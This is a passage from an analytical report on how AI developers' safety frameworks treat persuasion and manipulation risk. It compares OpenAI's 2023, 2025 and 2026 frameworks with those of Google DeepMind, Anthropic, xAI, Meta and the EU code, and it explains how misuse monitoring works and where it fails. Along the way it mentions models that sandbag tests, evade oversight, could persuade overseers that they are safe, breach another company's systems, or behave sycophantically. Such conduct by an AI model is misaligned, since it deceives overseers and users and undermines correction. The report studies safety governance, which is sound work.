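- Medium: about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or as a conversation with an ordinary person chosen at random.
- High: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections.
- Critical: persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

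OpenAI could release a model only if its risk rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion in their system cards, which permitted their release.

OpenAI called the levels speculative, and the gap between medium and high is very wide. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved people about 13 points and randomly chosen laypeople moved them 4.7, so current models have passed the medium benchmark for conversation. But nobody has measured how persuasive a country-wide change agent is, and a chat experiment would miss any effect that comes from fame or office. An evaluator using the 2023 levels today couldn't tell whether a model had reached "high", the rating that would have blocked its release.

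### The 2025 definition of severe harm

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced these rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a risk if it passes five tests:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
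- Measurable: evaluations can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario would reach the threshold for severe harm.
- Net new: people could not have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost, or with those perpetrators.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

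Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met the criteria in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI put five other risks, including nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform in tests, into "research categories" for further study. It put persuasion in neither group.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle persuasion through its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for content provenance, which help people trace where a picture or text came from. Provenance could help expose a forged document, but it may do little against a good argument. In the experiment Hedrih reported, labelling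 political messages "AI-generated" did not change how much they persuaded people.

Some social abilities remained in the framework in other categories. The 2023 persuasion category had included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). The 2025 framework puts social engineering under "long-range autonomy" and deception under "undermining safeguards", both research categories. OpenAI's preparedness staff might therefore still be concerned about a model that could talk an administrator out of a password during a cyberattack, while other teams would deal with one that could change a million votes.

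### Persuasion against the five tests

OpenAI published only an overall verdict, that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It linked this verdict to its definition of severe harm but did not go through the tests one by one, so the five verdicts below are not OpenAI's.

Persuasion could plausibly cause severe harm. During an epidemic, for example, a widely used chatbot could argue against vaccination, and some of the people it convinced would die.

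Persuasion only partly meets OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable. Experiments measure persuasive effects well, but OpenAI wants a measurement that closely tracks severe harm, and that harm also depends on how many people engage with a persuader, which varies far more than the effect of each conversation. Biology tests have a similar weakness, since OpenAI tests whether a model can help with steps such as acquiring and releasing a pathogen, and has to infer the danger from the results. That inference is more reasonable for biology because a lack of expertise probably holds back many would-be bioterrorists, whereas a propagandist's main problem is finding an audience.

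OpenAI's testing process also suits some risks better than others. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, which are meant to keep up with frequent releases. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, provide further evidence. A persuasion experiment with volunteers could be a deep dive, but an automated persuasion test would need simulated people, and the results can exaggerate effects and may put models in the wrong order.

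Whether the harm is severe depends on the size of the audience. Suppose the vaccine lowers a person's risk of dying by 1 in 1,000, and each conversation with the chatbot has a 10% chance of stopping someone from having it. To cause 2,000 deaths, the chatbot would need

2,000 ÷ (0.10 × 0.001) = 20 million conversations.

If 2% of users discussed vaccination with the chatbot, it would need a billion users to pass this test. Persuasion can therefore pass, but in this example only if the persuader is one of the most popular chatbots in the world. A propagandist with a few hundred followers would reach far too few people.

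Persuasion probably meets the "net new" criterion, even though governments and campaigns spread propaganda long before 2021. Holding 20 million conversations of 14 minutes each would take about 2,600 people working full-time for a year and cost £56 million in wages at £12 an hour. A government could afford that and a small group couldn't, but a model would let the small group hold that many conversations.

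The last test is the hardest for persuasion to meet. Most of the opinion change in the 2026 experiments faded within 10 months, and health officials would have time to answer a campaign that needed millions of conversations. The exceptions are cases where people act before anyone corrects them, because changing their minds later wouldn't reverse a death from the disease or the result of an election.

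On this analysis, the case for excluding persuasion rests mostly on the fifth test and partly on the second.

### The dispute over the change

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, also thinks the fifth test is the only technical explanation for the exclusion. He traces the test to Meta, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria. He accepts some of the logic, because a company has less need to prepare for a harm that people can deal with once it starts. But he objects that persuasion could be hard to stop, since the people who would have to stop it might have been persuaded not to. A model at the old critical level could presumably convince people that it wasn't at that level. He also argues that a framework should track risks long before they become problems, and worries that OpenAI will put off dealing with persuasion until it is too late.

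His argument is strongest for the critical level, which no model is known to have reached. It applies less to a model that moves opinion by 13 points for a few weeks. Even a model at the critical level would have to reach the people with the power to switch it off, and some of them could avoid talking to it. But the point about preparing early doesn't depend on today's models being dangerous, and OpenAI could have addressed it by making persuasion a research category. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's o3 model recommended at least that step when he asked it to assess the company's reasoning, though a chatbot's agreement with its user is weak evidence.

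Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other research centres, told *Fortune* that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). This is an objection to the definition of severe harm, because a chatbot could ruin a few hundred lives and still fall far below the threshold.

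Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them. GPT-4.5 had received a medium rating only weeks before OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories, and a high rating would have blocked release. That timing fits her worry but doesn't show why OpenAI made the change. The new framework lets the company release models rated high in a tracked category if its safeguards are good enough, so it could have kept tracking persuasion without giving up any launches.

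An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who wasn't authorised to speak publicly, defended the decision. He told Goldman and Kahn that it seemed reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, because it is hard to evaluate before release. He also considered it a vaguer and more ambivalent risk than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The experiments support his view that the risk is ambivalent, since the same ability can be used to talk someone into a conspiracy theory or out of one. He is right that pre-release tests are difficult, but by late 2026 several teams had shown that good ones are possible.

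### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, as Flynn, King and Dragan announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The company made it a "critical capability level", meaning a level at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a spokesperson said the company had developed new evaluations involving human participants.

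Under the April 2026 wording of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", so that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Before releasing the model to the public, Google DeepMind must apply safeguards and make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

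Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and may change it significantly. The framework doesn't quantify "substantially" or list the high-stakes contexts, so someone outside the company couldn't tell whether a model had reached the level even if they knew its exact persuasive effect.

Under OpenAI's fifth test, slow, reversible harm is a reason not to track a risk at all. Google DeepMind notes that manipulation does harm more slowly than other risks and that society can defend itself, but it treats these points only as a reason not to demand costlier protection against theft of the model. It recommends the same security for manipulation as for its CBRN and cyber levels.

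In April 2026, the company also introduced "tracked capability levels" to catch less extreme risks earlier. One covers CBRN weapons, and another covers models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight. There is none for manipulation or cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore assesses CBRN risk against both kinds of level, but has no lower level for a model that could do significant but not severe harm through manipulation.

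Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among the four areas where severe risk is most likely to arise. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the framework's level for manipulation. However, Kowal and colleagues think Google's study had too few data points to tell whether the model had become better at manipulation.

### The EU code and OpenAI's second framework

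Goldman and Kahn report that while the EU's code of practice was still a draft, some members of the European Parliament complained that it had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final version made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that providers must always assess. Its safety and security chapter describes this as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

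Companies that sign the chapter agree to evaluate their models for each of the four risks using state-of-the-art methods. They also agree to set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. For other risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable, but not for manipulation. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, and show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

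OpenAI explains how it meets the code and a Californian law on advanced AI in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which accompanies the Preparedness Framework. The newer document sets a much lower bar for serious harm than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. In the vaccination example, about 500,000 conversations would be enough to pass 50 deaths, compared with 20 million to meet the older definition, though deaths spread over a winter might not count as one incident.

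The framework has a table of three risk tiers for each of cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. For instance, a model reaches the second cyber tier if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The section on harmful manipulation is a single paragraph without a table. OpenAI writes that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than evaluations before release.

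Novelty alone doesn't explain the missing table. OpenAI published its tiers for loss of control, even though it calls most of them exploratory. It had also written four levels for persuasion in 2023, which it could have revised. Unless OpenAI has tiers that it hasn't published, the paragraph is hard to reconcile with the code's requirement.

When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it, as a precaution. It can't do the same for manipulation, because without tiers there is no threshold.

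In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The Preparedness Framework would not have required any of these measures if OpenAI had instead found strong evidence that Astra was an exceptional persuader.

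OpenAI is rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's August announcement focuses on monitoring, alignment and security, and doesn't mention persuasion. The company was still applying the April 2025 framework in September, when it confirmed Astra's critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

### Other developers

In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Its recent system cards, however, refer to a "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation and report tests with simulated influence campaigns.

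xAI assesses manipulation under its own framework as a "dual-use" capability, one with both good and harmful uses, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. In April 2026 its only test was the codeword game MakeMeSay, which shows that a company can track a risk and still measure it poorly. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not persuasion.

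| Framework or rules | Status of persuasion or manipulation | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Tracked, with four levels | Tests before release |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Neither tracked nor a research category | Usage rules and misuse investigations |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Listed as a risk, without a tier table | Mostly monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | One exploratory critical level | Experiments with people |
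| Anthropic, 2026 | At least one numbered tier | Simulated influence campaigns |
| xAI, April 2026 | Assessed as a dual-use capability | A game between models |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not covered | None under the framework |
| EU code | One of four risks that providers must always assess | Evaluations and measurable tiers |

Most of these companies now give manipulation some formal status, so OpenAI's 2025 exclusion is no longer typical. But the table can't show how seriously each company treats a result. Of the developers' current documents, Google DeepMind's comes closest to specifying what would happen after a high score, but the company decides privately what counts as high.

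### Does exclusion keep a risk unmeasured?

OpenAI's second test could become circular. If the company can't measure a risk well, it doesn't track the risk. It then has less reason to pay for better measurements, so the risk remains hard to measure. A company could leave persuasion untracked for years without anyone deciding that it was safe.

Research categories seem designed to prevent this. For each one, OpenAI promises to develop its account of how the harm could happen, work on rigorous evaluations, and publish summaries where feasible. Nuclear weapons are a research category even though OpenAI says nobody can fully study them outside classified settings. OpenAI made no such promise for persuasion, although it said it would keep studying its models' persuasive and relational abilities.

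Google DeepMind's experience gives the argument some support. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says that manipulation is inherently difficult to test because it changes people subtly and its effects depend on topic, culture and context. The company had nonetheless set a critical capability level for it, and six months later it published nine experiments with all the materials needed to repeat them. It plans to extend the research to audio, images, video and AI agents.

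However, Flynn and colleagues say that the new level built on earlier research, and El-Sayed and colleagues had published their work on persuasion the year before. Perhaps the company added the level because its researchers already knew how to study manipulation. If so, the framework was as much a result of the measurement work as a cause of it, and a line in OpenAI's framework might not have led to the same experiments.

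OpenAI also doesn't have to invent the evaluations itself. The measurability test is whether it can "construct or adopt" suitable ones, and it could now adopt Google DeepMind's materials or copy the design that Hackenburg and colleagues used. So the circle is weaker than it was in April 2025, provided that someone at OpenAI looks at the question again. The framework commits the company to reviewing its tracked categories periodically, but not to reconsidering each risk it has left out.

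### Watching for misuse after release

There is a good argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring. A laboratory experiment can't show who will misuse a model or whether they will find an audience. A company that monitors its own service can see real operations and ban the accounts behind them, which is how OpenAI caught the Russian and Iranian operations. OpenAI can also change a hosted model quickly, as it did when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days.

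Monitoring works best against people who misuse a model repeatedly. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 belongs to an influence operation, and an automated monitor flags 90% of those and 0.1% of innocent ones. Out of 100 million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 100,000, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Counting alarms by account solves most of this problem. An account with 50 conversations would set off about 45 alarms if it belonged to an operation, and usually none if it didn't. Staff would still have to check the flagged accounts, since an honest advertising agency might set off many alarms too.

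This method would miss a fraudster who needs only one conversation. It would also be little use if the chatbot itself were pressuring its users, because there would be no suspicious account to find. Users might not report it either, since they are poor at noticing when a chatbot's claims are false. A monitor also mostly counts attempts, because transcripts seldom show what people did afterwards.

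A developer also can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers. The Llama model that Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive was small enough to run on a laptop. A developer can't take back a model like that after releasing it for download, so any test that might change the decision to release it has to come first.
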